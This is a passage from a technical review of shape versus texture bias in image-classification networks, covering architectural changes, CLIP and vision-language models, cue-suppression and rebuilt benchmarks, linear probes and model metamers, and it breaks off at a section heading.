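### Architectural changes that raise shape bias

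Part of Kayyam's position survives these objections, since changes to a network's design can shift it towards shape without any new training images. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*, took the idea from the visual cortex, where only a few neurons respond strongly to any one image. For each filter, their method keeps the strongest responses across the image and sets the rest to zero:

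*x*′<sub>ik</sub> = *x*<sub>ik</sub> if |*x*<sub>ik</sub>| is among the *K* largest values for filter *i*, and 0 otherwise,

where *x*<sub>ik</sub> is the response of filter *i* at position *k*.

When Li and colleagues kept only the strongest 10% or 20% of responses in AlexNet and VGG-16, without retraining, the networks' shape bias was at least as high as that of the vision transformers in the same benchmark. This is probably because strong responses mark distinctive parts of an object, while texture produces many weak responses. When they synthesised images from the weak responses alone, most of the structure disappeared and texture remained.

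They also trained a ResNet-18 with the method on two sets of ten ImageNet classes. Accuracy on restyled images rose from 49.3% to 55.4% in one set and from 52.4% to 59.7% in the other, and accuracy on ordinary photographs also rose slightly. However, the researchers had chosen classes with distinctive shapes, on which such a method should do best. Gains like these may not carry over to other datasets. Kayyam's sparse network lost its advantage on textured versions of two standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing.

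Another option is to widen the area that each unit covers. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) changed the pooling step of a trained ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50, so that it compares values two positions apart instead of adjacent ones. This covers a wider area with the same number of values. They kept the convolutional weights fixed and trained only a new final layer for each dataset. They also tested an existing network whose convolutions were similarly spread out during its ImageNet training. The table gives accuracy in percent.

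| Dataset | Standard | Wider pooling | Wider convolutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 54.5 | 53.6 | 57.6 |
| Silhouettes | 92.9 | 93.4 | 95.0 |
| Anime faces | 70.8 | 69.2 | 75.1 |
| Traffic signs | 84.7 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| Textures | 46.6 | 42.9 | 46.8 |
| Dog breeds | 71.5 | 58.7 | 45.0 |

Sawada and colleagues conclude that wider pooling induces shape bias, but they did not run a cue-conflict test. Wider pooling greatly reduced performance on dog breeds and only slightly improved it on silhouettes and traffic signs, so it may mostly make texture harder to use. The network with wider convolutions improved on all four datasets where shape should matter most, which is better evidence for an architectural effect, although it lost even more on dog breeds.

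### Scale and language

The networks discussed so far are small by current standards, and most were trained on about a million photographs. In 2023, *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* reported a record level of agreement with people on shape and texture. Li and colleagues describe the model's shape bias as near human. Results from one very large model aren't enough to separate the effect of size from that of training data, but they show that a high shape bias was possible without restyled images or training that simulates childhood visual development.

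Many large models also learn from text. CLIP, for example, learns to match photographs with their captions, and can then classify an image by finding the class name that fits it best. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) measured a shape bias of about 60% for a CLIP model built on a large vision transformer in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*. Training on captions doesn't explain this by itself, because a CLIP model built on ResNet-50 scored only 20.8%, slightly below an ordinary ImageNet-trained ResNet-50.

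That 39-point gap is the best evidence that architecture can matter a great deal. It is slightly larger than the 36 points that the combined augmentations added to ResNet-50's score without longer training. The transformer is also a much larger network, so its design may not be the only reason for the gap. But a deeper ResNet trained as a CLIP model reached only 25.4%, which suggests that extra depth alone is not enough.

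Training also affects the shape bias of these transformers. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, a CLIP transformer's shape bias fell from 59.8% to 32.1%. The architecture was the same, so something about ImageNet training pushed the network back towards texture. Kayyam predicts this kind of shift for convolutional networks.

Training on captions is not necessary for a shape bias either. Kim and colleagues tested three versions of DINOv2, a family of transformers trained on a large collection of images without captions, and all three were biased toward shape on both the original and the rebuilt test. Three OpenCLIP models, which are trained with captions, were biased toward shape on the rebuilt test, but only one had a clear shape bias on the original.

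Vision-language models connect an image network like CLIP's to a language model, so users can ask questions about a picture. Gavrikov and colleagues showed a range of these models the cue-conflict images and asked which of the sixteen categories best described each image. Shape bias ranged from 47.9% for GPT-4V to 73.8% for a version of InstructBLIP, and most models scored around 60%. GPT-4V refused to answer about a tenth of the questions, but refusals don't count towards the score.

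Using a larger language model did not reliably increase shape bias. In the LLaVA-NeXT family, shape bias fell slightly, from 59.2% to 57.2% and then 56.0%, as the language model grew from 7 to 13 and then 34 billion parameters. In the older LLaVA 1.5 family, it rose from 61.4% with the smaller of the two available language models to 64.1% with the larger.

The wording of the question made more difference. Gavrikov and colleagues asked models to identify the "primary shape" or the "primary texture" in the image, and had a language model search for more effective prompts. For InternVL-Chat 1.1, whose shape bias was 68.3% with a neutral question, the prompts changed the score to between 49% and 72%. The search used the test images, so these are the extremes it could find, not typical results. It was much easier to move the model towards texture than further towards shape.

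People respond to instructions in a similar way. In the experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, telling participants to ignore shape lowered their shape bias from 96% to about 70%. For both people and models, the score partly reflects how the observer interprets the task, and a model's answers can change even when its weights stay the same.

Editing the images affected shape bias far more than changing the prompts did. InternVL-Chat 1.1 had a shape bias of 91.7% on images with heavy noise and 6.1% on images cut into small, shuffled patches. At these extremes, one of the cues has almost disappeared, so the figures reflect how much the answers depend on the available cues more than a change in preference.

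Most convolutional networks with standard ImageNet training have a shape bias between about 0.2 and 0.4. Lu and colleagues write that this range is typical of neural networks whatever the architecture, training data or objective, but that is wrong, because the CLIP transformers and most of the vision-language models score well above it, and the 22-billion-parameter transformer came close to people. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that greater scale has not reliably closed the gap with people.

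Results on the hidden shapes of IllusionBench support the narrower claim. Lu and colleagues told three large multimodal models to look for a shape in the scene. Gemini 2.0 Flash found 21.2% of the shapes, GPT-4o 15.2% and Llama 4 Scout 12.5%. The much smaller ResNet-50 with developmental training found 36.2%. As of late 2026, these three multimodal models are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to how well the newest ones recognise shape.

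## Tests that remove a cue, and rebuilt benchmarks

Most of the shape-bias scores so far come from the same 1,280 images, which Geirhos and colleagues made with style transfer. A flaw in those images could distort both the measured effect of augmentation and the measured gap between people and networks. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy networks lose when one cue is weakened, instead of using images with conflicting cues. Kim and colleagues built new images and a new score. Both groups reject the original measurement, but for partly different reasons, and their results don't always agree.

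### What is wrong with the conflict images

Burgert and colleagues object that the textures in the original test also contain colour and local shape. Their example is an image that combines a boat's shape with the "texture" of chairs. The objection is fair for man-made objects, whose textures came from pictures of many copies of the object side by side. A network that answers "chair" may be responding to a chair leg, which is local shape.

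Another objection is that the texture covers the background as well as the object. This matters because removing the background texture was enough to give one trained ResNet-50 a shape bias.

The remaining criticism of how the images were used is that people in the study answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. The icons can't explain why networks preferred texture, and they probably explain little of people's preference for shape, since people still chose the right category for 90% of the texture-only images.

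Even with perfect images, a cue-conflict test would measure only which cue a network prefers. Burgert and colleagues wanted to measure reliance, their term for how much a network needs each cue in ordinary photographs, where shape and texture agree.

### Removing one cue at a time

They took 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of sixteen everyday categories, and altered them in four ways:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, each about 75 pixels wide.
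- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide.
- To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter.
- To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

A bilateral filter is a blur that tries to spare strong edges. It replaces the value *I*<sub>p</sub> of each pixel *p* with a weighted average of the pixels *q* around it, using the weights

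*w*<sub>pq</sub> = exp(−‖*p* − *q*‖² / 2σ<sub>s</sub>² − |*I*<sub>p</sub> − *I*<sub>q</sub>|² / 2σ<sub>c</sub>²).

The filter's first term gives less weight to distant pixels, and its second gives less weight to pixels of a different colour. Two neighbouring hairs in a cat's fur have similar colours, so the filter averages them. A black cat and a white wall differ in colour, so the boundary between them stays fairly sharp.

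Twenty people took part. The timing followed the original experiment, but the participants chose from a grid of written category names instead of icons. They could also answer "not clear". Nobody saw more than one version of the same photograph.

The table shows the results for people and seven of the twelve networks. Each figure is retained accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

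| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard recipe | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 93 | 42 | 90 | 96 |
| MobileNetV3 | 80 | 22 | 76 | 86 |
| Vision transformer | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
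| CLIP vision transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The standard ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy when a filter weakened texture and almost three quarters when shuffling disrupted local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. Training the same architecture with a modern recipe more than doubled the accuracy it retained under the finer shuffling.

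People did much better than the standard network on the finely shuffled photographs, but Baker and colleagues found the reverse when they rearranged the parts of silhouettes. The difference makes sense because a shuffled photograph keeps texture and colour that people can use, while a silhouette has neither. Baker and colleagues also moved whole parts with their contours largely intact, whereas shuffling on a grid cuts through the contours.

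The comparison with people depends on how the researchers scored the networks. They counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 0.5. When they instead accepted the most probable category, which is closer to how people choose a button, the standard ResNet-50 retained 36% under local disruption, still far less than people, while ConvNeXt V2 retained 75%, almost the same as people. The best modern networks may therefore not be far behind people on this test.

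The sixteen broad categories also make texture look less important than it is on the full ImageNet task. Across all 1,000 classes, a ResNet-50 retained on average 62% of its accuracy on images with weakened texture and 24% on images with disrupted local shape. Local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes. Corn, zebras and stone walls were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape.

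### What the alterations leave behind, and what they add

Kayyam replies that suppression doesn't fully remove either cue. A piece 37 pixels wide can still contain an eye, and filtered fur can still look like fur. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge this and measured how much of each cue remained. They scored texture by the contrast within small areas and the amount of fine detail, and shape by how well the edges in the altered image matched those in the original. On scales where the untouched photograph scores 1, texture scored 0.52 after the bilateral filter, and shape scored 0.18 after the 6 × 6 shuffle. Shuffling may therefore have reduced the network's accuracy more simply because it removed more of the shape than the filter removed of the texture.

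Shuffling also adds something, namely a grid of false edges. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied the borders from a shuffled image onto the unshuffled photograph, in lines two pixels wide. Retained accuracy in percent was as follows:

| Network | 4 × 4 lines only | 4 × 4 shuffled | 8 × 8 lines only | 8 × 8 shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard recipe | 81 | 55 | 54 | 7 |
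| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 87 | 84 | 55 | 34 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 96 | 86 | 91 | 35 |

With the finer grid, the lines alone reduced the standard ResNet-50's accuracy about half as much as the full shuffle did. The lines also interrupt some contours, so part of this drop still comes from lost shape information. But "reliance on local shape" poorly describes why a network mislabels a complete, correctly arranged photograph when thin lines are drawn over it.

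### What the modern recipe shows about augmentation

The improvement from 28% to 62% looks like strong evidence that training changes which cues a network needs, especially since the architecture stayed the same. It is weaker evidence about augmentation in particular, because any of several changes to the training could have produced the gain. The standard network was trained for 100 epochs with random crops and mirroring. The modern one was trained for 600 epochs with a different optimiser, loss function and learning rate, and with several kinds of regularisation. Its augmentations included Mixup (blending two photographs and their labels), CutMix (pasting a rectangle from one photograph into another) and random erasing (blanking out a rectangle).

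CutMix and random erasing also put straight borders into the training images, which may have made the modern network less sensitive to the borders that shuffling creates. Burgert and colleagues mention this possibility as a limitation. It is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the 8 × 8 lines in the grid-line control reduced the modern network's accuracy as much as the standard network's, yet the modern network retained about five times as much accuracy after shuffling.

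Architecture or network size also matters in this test. According to the published settings, MobileNetV3 and EfficientNetV2 were trained with the same recipe, but under local disruption MobileNetV3 retained 22% of its accuracy and EfficientNetV2 retained 42%. MobileNetV3 has less than a quarter as many parameters, so the difference could come from size, architecture, or both.

Retained accuracy after shuffling also doesn't establish what a network relies on. The network may never have used the arrangement of the object's parts, or it may have used that arrangement but can manage with other cues. Taken literally, the modern ResNet-50's score shows that it depends less on intact local shape, not that it uses shape more.

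### Matching the amount of damage

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for the unequal damage. They also noticed that edge comparisons can be misleading, because shifting a photograph sideways by five pixels greatly lowers the shape scores that Burgert's group used, even though the object's shape hasn't changed.

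Their alternative measures how much harder an alteration makes it to tell the categories apart. They describe each image by the strength of patterns of different sizes in 21 overlapping regions, and compress the description to at most 15 numbers chosen to separate the sixteen categories of unaltered images. Write *z*<sub>i</sub> for the resulting description of image *i*, μ<sub>k</sub> for the average of category *k*, which has *n*<sub>k</sub> images, and μ for the overall average. Separability is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them:

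*J* = Σ<sub>k</sub> *n*<sub>k</sub>‖μ<sub>k</sub> − μ‖² / Σ<sub>k</sub> Σ<sub>i in k</sub> ‖*z*<sub>i</sub> − μ<sub>k</sub>‖².

The damage is 1 − *J*<sub>altered</sub> / *J*<sub>clean</sub>. If *J* is 4 for the clean photographs and 3 for the blurred ones, the damage from blurring is 0.25.

Jiang and colleagues used a Gaussian blur to weaken texture and a smooth warp to disrupt shape without cutting the image up, and varied the strength of each. When the blur and the warp did equal damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from the blur. The researchers conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, which reverses the ranking in the earlier study.

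Replacing the shuffle with a warp seems to have changed the ranking by itself, so matching the damage is probably not the main reason for the reversal. Jiang and colleagues report one pair of settings in detail, and the damage was not matched at those settings. Four of the five networks still lost more from the blur than from the warp. ResNet-50, for example, retained 64% after blurring and 72% after warping. A blur also softens contours, so it removes some local shape along with the texture.

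The researchers fitted the damage index to the same 800 photographs on which they then measured the damage. An intermediate step used up to 512 dimensions, and with so few images for that many dimensions, some of the measured separability may be specific to those photographs. Other distance measures gave broadly similar trends, but they have the same problem if they use the same fitted descriptions.

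Suppression tests don't yet settle whether a standard network relies more on shape or on texture. The result depends on how the images are altered, and there is no agreed measure for comparing the strength of a shuffle with that of a blur.

### Rebuilding the images and the score

Kim and colleagues kept the original benchmark's aim of comparing shape and texture but rejected its method. They first tested whether people could recognise both cues in its images. When asked to name both, people identified the shape 78% of the time and the texture only 42% of the time. Agreement between people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture.

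This helps to explain why people in the original experiment did so badly when told to report texture. The shapes could have interfered, or style transfer could have spoiled the textures. The new figure of 42% comes from a web survey with a different procedure, but it suggests that many of the textures are hard to recognise even when people can report both cues.

Kim and colleagues object to the ratio, because it hides how well a network recognises either cue, and to the restriction to sixteen categories. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, its answer counts as "cat", because "rabbit" isn't one of the sixteen. Across a group of convolutional networks, correct shape answers rose from 4% with all 1,000 labels to 20% with sixteen, and correct texture answers rose from 21% to 30%. The restriction increased correct shape answers more than correct texture answers, so it can't be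 the source of the texture bias.

For their own benchmark, they chose ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and cheetahs. They collected 300 photographs of each. To make a shape image, they cut out the object, blurred its interior and drew the contours that were left in white on black. To make a texture image, they cropped patches from inside the object and rearranged them so that no outline remained. People named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures correctly.

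The new score uses the position of the correct label in the network's ranking of all 1,000 classes. For *N* images in which the correct label has rank *r*<sub>i</sub>,

sensitivity = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> 1/*r*<sub>i</sub>.

Suppose a network ranks the correct label first, second and tenth on three shape images. Its shape sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.53, whereas its ordinary accuracy would be 0.33, because only the first image counts as correct. If the ranks on three texture images are first, first and fourth, its texture sensitivity is (1 + 1 + 0.25)/3 = 0.75. The researchers define shape preference as shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities, here 0.53/1.28, or about 42%.

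The separate sensitivities are an improvement, but "preference" is a misleading name for the ratio. Each new image contains only one cue, so shape and texture never conflict. The ratio compares how well a network recognises a clock from its contours with how well it recognises a strawberry from its surface. It can't show which cue the network would follow if a clock had the surface of a strawberry.

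The result also depends on the categories. When Kim and colleagues repeated their analysis with categories that have no distinctive shape or texture, none of the methods meant to encourage shape bias had a statistically significant effect. They take this as a reason to use distinctive categories, which makes the measurement clearer but limits how far the results apply to ImageNet as a whole.

### Thirty-two versions of ResNet-50

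To test the benchmark, Kim and colleagues compared 32 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. One used random crops alone, and the others used methods from five families. One family, mixed augmentation, blends images or masks parts of them, as Mixup and CutMix do. Another, adversarial training, makes tiny changes to each training image that are chosen to make the network fail, and trains the network to resist them. The table gives the range within each family.

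| Training | Networks | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape bias on the original images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 1 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22% |
| Mixed augmentation | 8 | 0.75–0.85 | 0.60–0.74 | 19–22% |
| Texture distortion | 5 | 0.62–0.80 | 0.52–0.60 | 27–36% |
| Conflicting cues, with shape as the label | 3 | 0.68–0.73 | 0.51–0.55 | 23–37% |
| Contrastive training | 3 | 0.59–0.67 | 0.43–0.53 | 16–31% |
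| Adversarial training | 12 | 0.43–0.66 | 0.50–0.55 | 27–74% |

The two benchmarks agree on texture distortion, the family closest to the noise and blur in the experiments by Hermann and colleagues. Compared with the baseline, all five networks had a higher shape bias on the original images and recognised the new shape images better. Their texture sensitivity hardly changed, so the gain came from better use of shape, which the original ratio could not have shown.

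Mixed augmentation considerably raised sensitivity to both shape and texture, but all eight networks scored slightly below the baseline on the original conflict test. These networks come from the same collection of recipes as Burgert's modern ResNet-50, so we have results from three kinds of test for nearly the same training. That training made the network better at recognising isolated shapes and isolated textures, and more tolerant of shuffling, but no more likely to choose shape when the two cues conflicted. The modern recipe seems to have made the network better at using whatever cues are available.

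In the contrastive networks, however, the higher shape preference on the new benchmark comes largely from weaker texture recognition. Kim and colleagues criticise the original ratio because it can rise in this way, but their own ratio has the same flaw.

The two tests' results differ most for adversarial training. On the original images, shape bias increased with the size of the alterations and reached 74%, the highest of any family. But the network that scored 74% had a shape sensitivity of only 0.43, the lowest of all 32 networks. Kim and colleagues regard the high score as an error of the original test, because people can barely see the alterations and there is no reason to expect such small changes to teach a network about shape.

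Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) independently found a similar split in *The Shape of Events*. They trained several ResNet-34s, smaller versions of ResNet-50, and tested them on the original conflict images and on ImageNet photographs reduced to edges.

| Training | Shape bias | Top-1 accuracy on edges | Top-1 accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.2% | 10.8% | 73.9% |
| Added noise | 25.8% | 10.3% | 74.4% |
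| Stylised and ordinary images | 42.8% | 25.8% | 72.2% |
| Adversarial | 57.2% | 4.4% | 66.0% |

The adversarially trained network had the highest shape bias and the worst accuracy on edges. Training on stylised images raised both shape bias and accuracy on edges. The same shape-bias score can therefore go with better or worse recognition of contours.

The high score may still be accurate. Resisting small changes to individual pixels plausibly requires a network to ignore fine detail, and much of the texture in a style-transfer image is fine detail. A network that no longer responds to that texture will classify these images by shape more often, even though it has learned nothing new about shape. If this explanation is right, adversarial training does increase the network's preference for shape, but that preference doesn't measure how well the network recognizes shapes.

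The differences between families call for some caution because the researchers compared each family with a single baseline network, and most families are small. Networks trained with the same recipe also vary. Among the adversarial networks, shape sensitivity was 0.66 with the smallest alterations, 0.51 with slightly larger ones and 0.57 with larger ones still. A difference of 0.1 between two individual networks is therefore weak evidence about their training. The gains from mixed augmentation are larger than 0.1 and appear in all eight networks.

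Kim and colleagues judged the benchmarks partly by whether they produced the expected results, such as a stronger shape preference after training on conflicting cues. Their own benchmark matched all five expectations. This is useful evidence only if the expectations are right, and the one for adversarial training is open to doubt.

The same check on Burgert's suppression measure detected no effect of texture distortion (p = 0.821) and associated training on conflicting cues with reliance on texture (p = 0.025). So the clearest agreement between the original and rebuilt benchmarks did not hold on the suppression test.

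### How a network can prefer texture and rely on local shape

One network can fit the claims of both Geirhos and colleagues and Burgert and colleagues, even though they sound incompatible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network adds up evidence for each class. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, local shape contributes 3 points to "cat" and texture contributes 2, while the strongest wrong class gets 2.5 points from accidental similarities. The network still chooses "cat" when texture is removed (3 to 2.5), but not when local shape is removed (2 to 2.5), so a suppression test would show that it relies on local shape.

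Suppose elephant skin covers the whole image but the cat's contours remain. The texture fills twice the area it filled in the photograph, so it might contribute 4 points to "elephant". "Elephant" would then beat "cat" by 4 to 3, and a conflict test would show a preference for texture. If the skin covers only the cat, it contributes 2 points and "cat" wins. The ResNet-50 followed this pattern when it switched from preferring texture to preferring shape after researchers removed the texture from the background.

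The disagreement also comes partly from how the tests define texture and shape. A chair fragment repeated across an image counts as texture in the original test, while a chair fragment in a photograph counts as local shape in Burgert's. Neither test shows that the network uses the whole outline, so networks could rely on local shape and still lack access to global shape, as Baker concluded.

Some findings hold across tests. Standard convolutional networks use shape less effectively than people, who choose shape over texture more often when the two conflict, recognise far more isolated contours and cope better with shuffled photographs. Changing how a fixed architecture is trained also makes a large difference to results on the conflict images, the isolated cues and the shuffled photographs. For the suppression test, however, the evidence comes from whole training recipes, so the results can't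 be attributed to augmentation alone.

It is less certain whether these training methods move a classifier towards shape or towards texture. Distorting texture during training favours shape on both the original and the rebuilt images, which supports the main result of Hermann and colleagues, but Burgert's measure did not detect this shift. Mixed augmentation and adversarial training appear to increase shape bias on one benchmark but not on the other. Whether the standard ResNet-50 is biased towards texture also depends on the test. It follows texture on the original conflict images but recognises isolated shapes and textures about equally well. It appears to rely more on shape or more on texture depending on whether researchers shuffle or warp the image.

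## What networks represent but do not use

A network's final answer doesn't reveal everything it has extracted from an image. ResNet-50's last layer, the readout, takes 2,048 numbers called features and adds them up with a different set of weights for each class. A network could follow texture because its features contain little information about shape, or because the readout gives that information little weight. In the second case, changing the readout's weights would be enough to make the network follow shape.

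### Linear probes

Researchers use a linear probe to test what a layer contains. They freeze the network, record the layer's responses *h* to a set of labelled images, and train a small classifier that gives class *k* the probability

exp(*w*<sub>k</sub> · *h* + *b*<sub>k</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*w*<sub>j</sub> · *h* + *b*<sub>j</sub>).

Only the probe's weights, *w* and *b*, change during training. Like the readout, the probe can only weight the responses and add them up, so if it succeeds, the layer holds the information in a form that is easy to use.

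Hermann and colleagues trained some probes to identify the shape in the cue-conflict images and others to identify the texture. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the probes identified 77.9% of the shapes and 65.6% of the textures. In ResNet-50, just before the final pooling step, they identified 66.2% of the shapes and 80.9% of the textures. The same ResNet-50's own classifications matched the shape in only 15.7% of the images. The probe had the advantage of training on conflict images, but the gap is large enough to show that the network discards or ignores a good deal of usable shape information.

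Some shape information disappears near the output. In AlexNet's fully connected layers, which follow the convolutions, shape became harder to decode and texture became easier. In ResNet-50, the probe's accuracy on shape fell at the final pooling step, which replaces each filter's 7 × 7 map of responses with its average. Averaging discards positions, so a loss of shape information is unsurprising, although the probe also has far fewer inputs after pooling.

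Finding information with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it, because the probe learns its own weights and the network's later layers may not use that information. A probe also can't show how prominent the information is, since shape can be decodable and still contribute little to how similar two images are inside the network. In the nearest-neighbour test by Hermann and colleagues, a supervised ResNet-50 matched the texture for 60.5% of the images and the shape for 4.3%.

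A successful probe also does not show what kind of shape a network encodes. These probes may partly have recognised particular objects. Each test image contained a new object or a new texture sample, but not necessarily both. The sizes of the training and test sets suggest that about three quarters of the test images showed an object that had appeared with another texture in the shape probe's training set, while only about a sixth showed a texture sample from the texture probe's training set. This difference makes AlexNet's apparent advantage for shape less convincing.

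Networks can encode a cue that they don't use. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) describes networks trained on images that combined a handwritten digit with an item of clothing. The clothing defined the class, but the digit predicted it perfectly during training. A new last layer, trained on images where the digit no longer predicted the class, still classified the clothing with high accuracy. This worked less well when the clothing was replaced by a small colour photograph, which is much harder to learn than a digit.

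### Where networks encode shape

A classifier can identify an object's shape category without representing its whole outline. In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) therefore defined shape as an object's silhouette and looked for it in two ways.

They first estimated how much of each layer responds to shape and how much to texture. They restyled photographs with five textures and formed two kinds of pairs: the same photograph in two textures, and photographs of different categories in the same texture. If a neuron's responses are strongly correlated across pairs with the same shape, it carries information about shape. For a correlation ρ, and assuming normally distributed responses, the shared information is at least −½ log(1 − ρ²). The researchers added up the correlations for each cue and converted the totals into percentages of the layer's neurons:

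| Stage of ResNet-50 | Shape, ordinary training | Shape, stylised training | Texture, ordinary training | Texture, stylised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 42.2% | 42.2% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 14.1% | 40.2% | 40.6% |
| 3 | 14.6% | 14.8% | 39.5% | 39.5% |
| 4 | 15.3% | 17.7% | 37.9% | 34.7% |
| 5 | 17.0% | 26.2% | 33.8% | 23.3% |

Training on Stylized-ImageNet changed the last two stages of ResNet-50 but barely changed the first three. In the last stage, the estimated number of shape neurons rose from 349 to 536. These estimates are not counts of neurons dedicated to shape. BagNet-9, whose windows are nine pixels wide, had an estimate of 276, so most of ResNet-50's 349 cannot be evidence that it encodes whole silhouettes.

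In a second, more direct method, Islam and colleagues froze each network and trained a few extra layers to mark which pixels belong to an object. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover, averaged over classes. ResNet-50 with ordinary ImageNet training scored 79.8%, compared with 58.0% for a network with random weights and 82.2% for one trained specifically for the task. The ImageNet network thus achieved about 90% of the improvement over random weights that task-specific training did, even though it had been trained only to classify whole images.

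On restyled images, the ordinary network's score for silhouettes dropped to 45.7%, while the stylised network scored 60.3%. When the extra layers also had to name the object at each pixel, the scores were only 8.5% and 26.4%. Islam and colleagues conclude that a network can encode a silhouette without encoding which object it belongs to. Some of the gap between the silhouette and naming scores is expected, however, because separating objects from the background is easier than naming them.

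### High shape bias without human-like shape perception

A high shape-bias score doesn't guarantee that a network can use the arrangement of an object's parts. The stylised ResNet-50 identified only 14.32% of the hidden shapes in IllusionBench, compared with 36.21% for the strongest diet-trained network. Lu and colleagues also measured how often a network's answer matched the surrounding scene instead of the hidden shape. For the strongest diet-trained network, its answer matched the scene in 20.07% of the pictures, compared with about 60% for most other models.

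The diet-trained network on the fastest schedule did worse. It found only 16.43% of the shapes, little better than the stylised network, although this schedule had also raised shape bias substantially.

Lu and colleagues then examined the features just before the readout with t-SNE, which maps images so that those with similar features lie close together. The stylised network, an ordinary ResNet-50 and a CLIP model all grouped the pictures by scene. Only the diet-trained networks grouped them by hidden shape, which suggests that the diet changed the features themselves. But t-SNE shows only the most prominent similarities, so a linear probe might still find the hidden shapes in the stylised network.

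*Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) used an odd-one-out test. Each trial combined a photograph with two scrambled versions made by matching its Gram matrices. A network's choice was the image whose features differed most from the other two. People chose the photograph 85.5% of the time, an ordinary ResNet-50 69.4%, and the stylised ResNet-50 only 52.6%. Guessing would give 33%.

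Wen and colleagues infer that the stylised network's shape bias comes mainly from local detail. The test may overstate this, because the two scrambled images also differ from each other in layout. A network that responds strongly to layout could therefore represent all three images as equally different and score badly.

Visual anagrams avoid this difficulty because the network only has to name what each picture shows. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* uses 72 pairs of generated pictures covering nine kinds of animal. The two pictures in a pair are made of the same pieces, arranged differently. A pair counts as correct only if the network names both animals, which would happen by chance about once in 81 pairs. An ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded on 16.7% of the pairs and a supervised vision transformer on 23.6%. SigLIP, a transformer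 of the same size trained with captions, reached 77.8%.

Stylised training, adversarial training and sparse activity all raised shape bias but had little or no effect on this score. The correlation between the two measures across 86 networks was 0.64, so one accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other. With 72 pairs, small gains are hard to detect, but the rise in shape bias from stylised training was large.

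The researchers also compared the networks' internal responses to different pairs of pictures. In ResNet-50, responses to pictures made of the same pieces remained more similar than responses to pictures of the same animal through the last layer. In EVA-CLIP, another transformer trained with captions, responses to pictures of the same animal were the more similar ones after the middle layers. ResNet-50's features themselves mostly reflect the pieces, so its failure isn't only in the readout.

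### Images that produce the same response

A conflict test doesn't reveal which changes to an image a network fails to register. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested this directly. A model metamer is an artificial image that produces nearly the same response in a network as a natural image. To make one, the researchers started with random noise *x*′ and adjusted its pixels to minimise

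‖*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)‖ / ‖*f*(*x*)‖,

where *x* is the natural image and *f* gives the responses at a chosen stage. If the responses match at one stage, they also match at every later stage, so the network gives both images the same label. The researchers kept a metamer only if its responses matched far better than those of two random photographs and its label was the same.

People then sorted the metamers into sixteen categories. If a network ignored only what people ignore when they recognise objects, a metamer of a cat would still look like a cat. Metamers from early stages were still recognisable, but for the last stages of standard networks, many looked like noise and people did little better than guessing. Networks trained without labels gave similar results.

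Feather and colleagues made metamers from an AlexNet and a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet to reduce texture bias, and people found them as hard to recognise as metamers from networks with ordinary training. The decline in recognition from early to late stages did not differ detectably between stylised and ordinary training (p = 0.979 for ResNet-50 and 0.487 for AlexNet). Texture bias therefore can't be the main reason these networks treat noise-like images as objects.

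In hindsight, there was little reason to expect restyling to make metamers more recognisable. Restyling teaches a network to ignore more differences between images, whereas a noise-like metamer shows that the network already ignores differences that matter to people. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because adversarial training also teaches a network to ignore changes, and it made metamers clearly more recognisable, though still not fully so. Random changes of the same size had no such benefit. The metamer and edge-image tests also measure different things, since the adversarially trained network in the study by Kihara and colleagues was the worst at recognising edge images.

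Metamers show that a network responds in the same way to some images that people can't recognise, but they may not be typical of all the images it treats alike. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a different method to search for images that a network treats alike. For the late layers of standard networks, its images were much easier for other networks to recognise than metamers, even though they differed more from the original photograph. This comparison did not include human observers.

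### Features or readout

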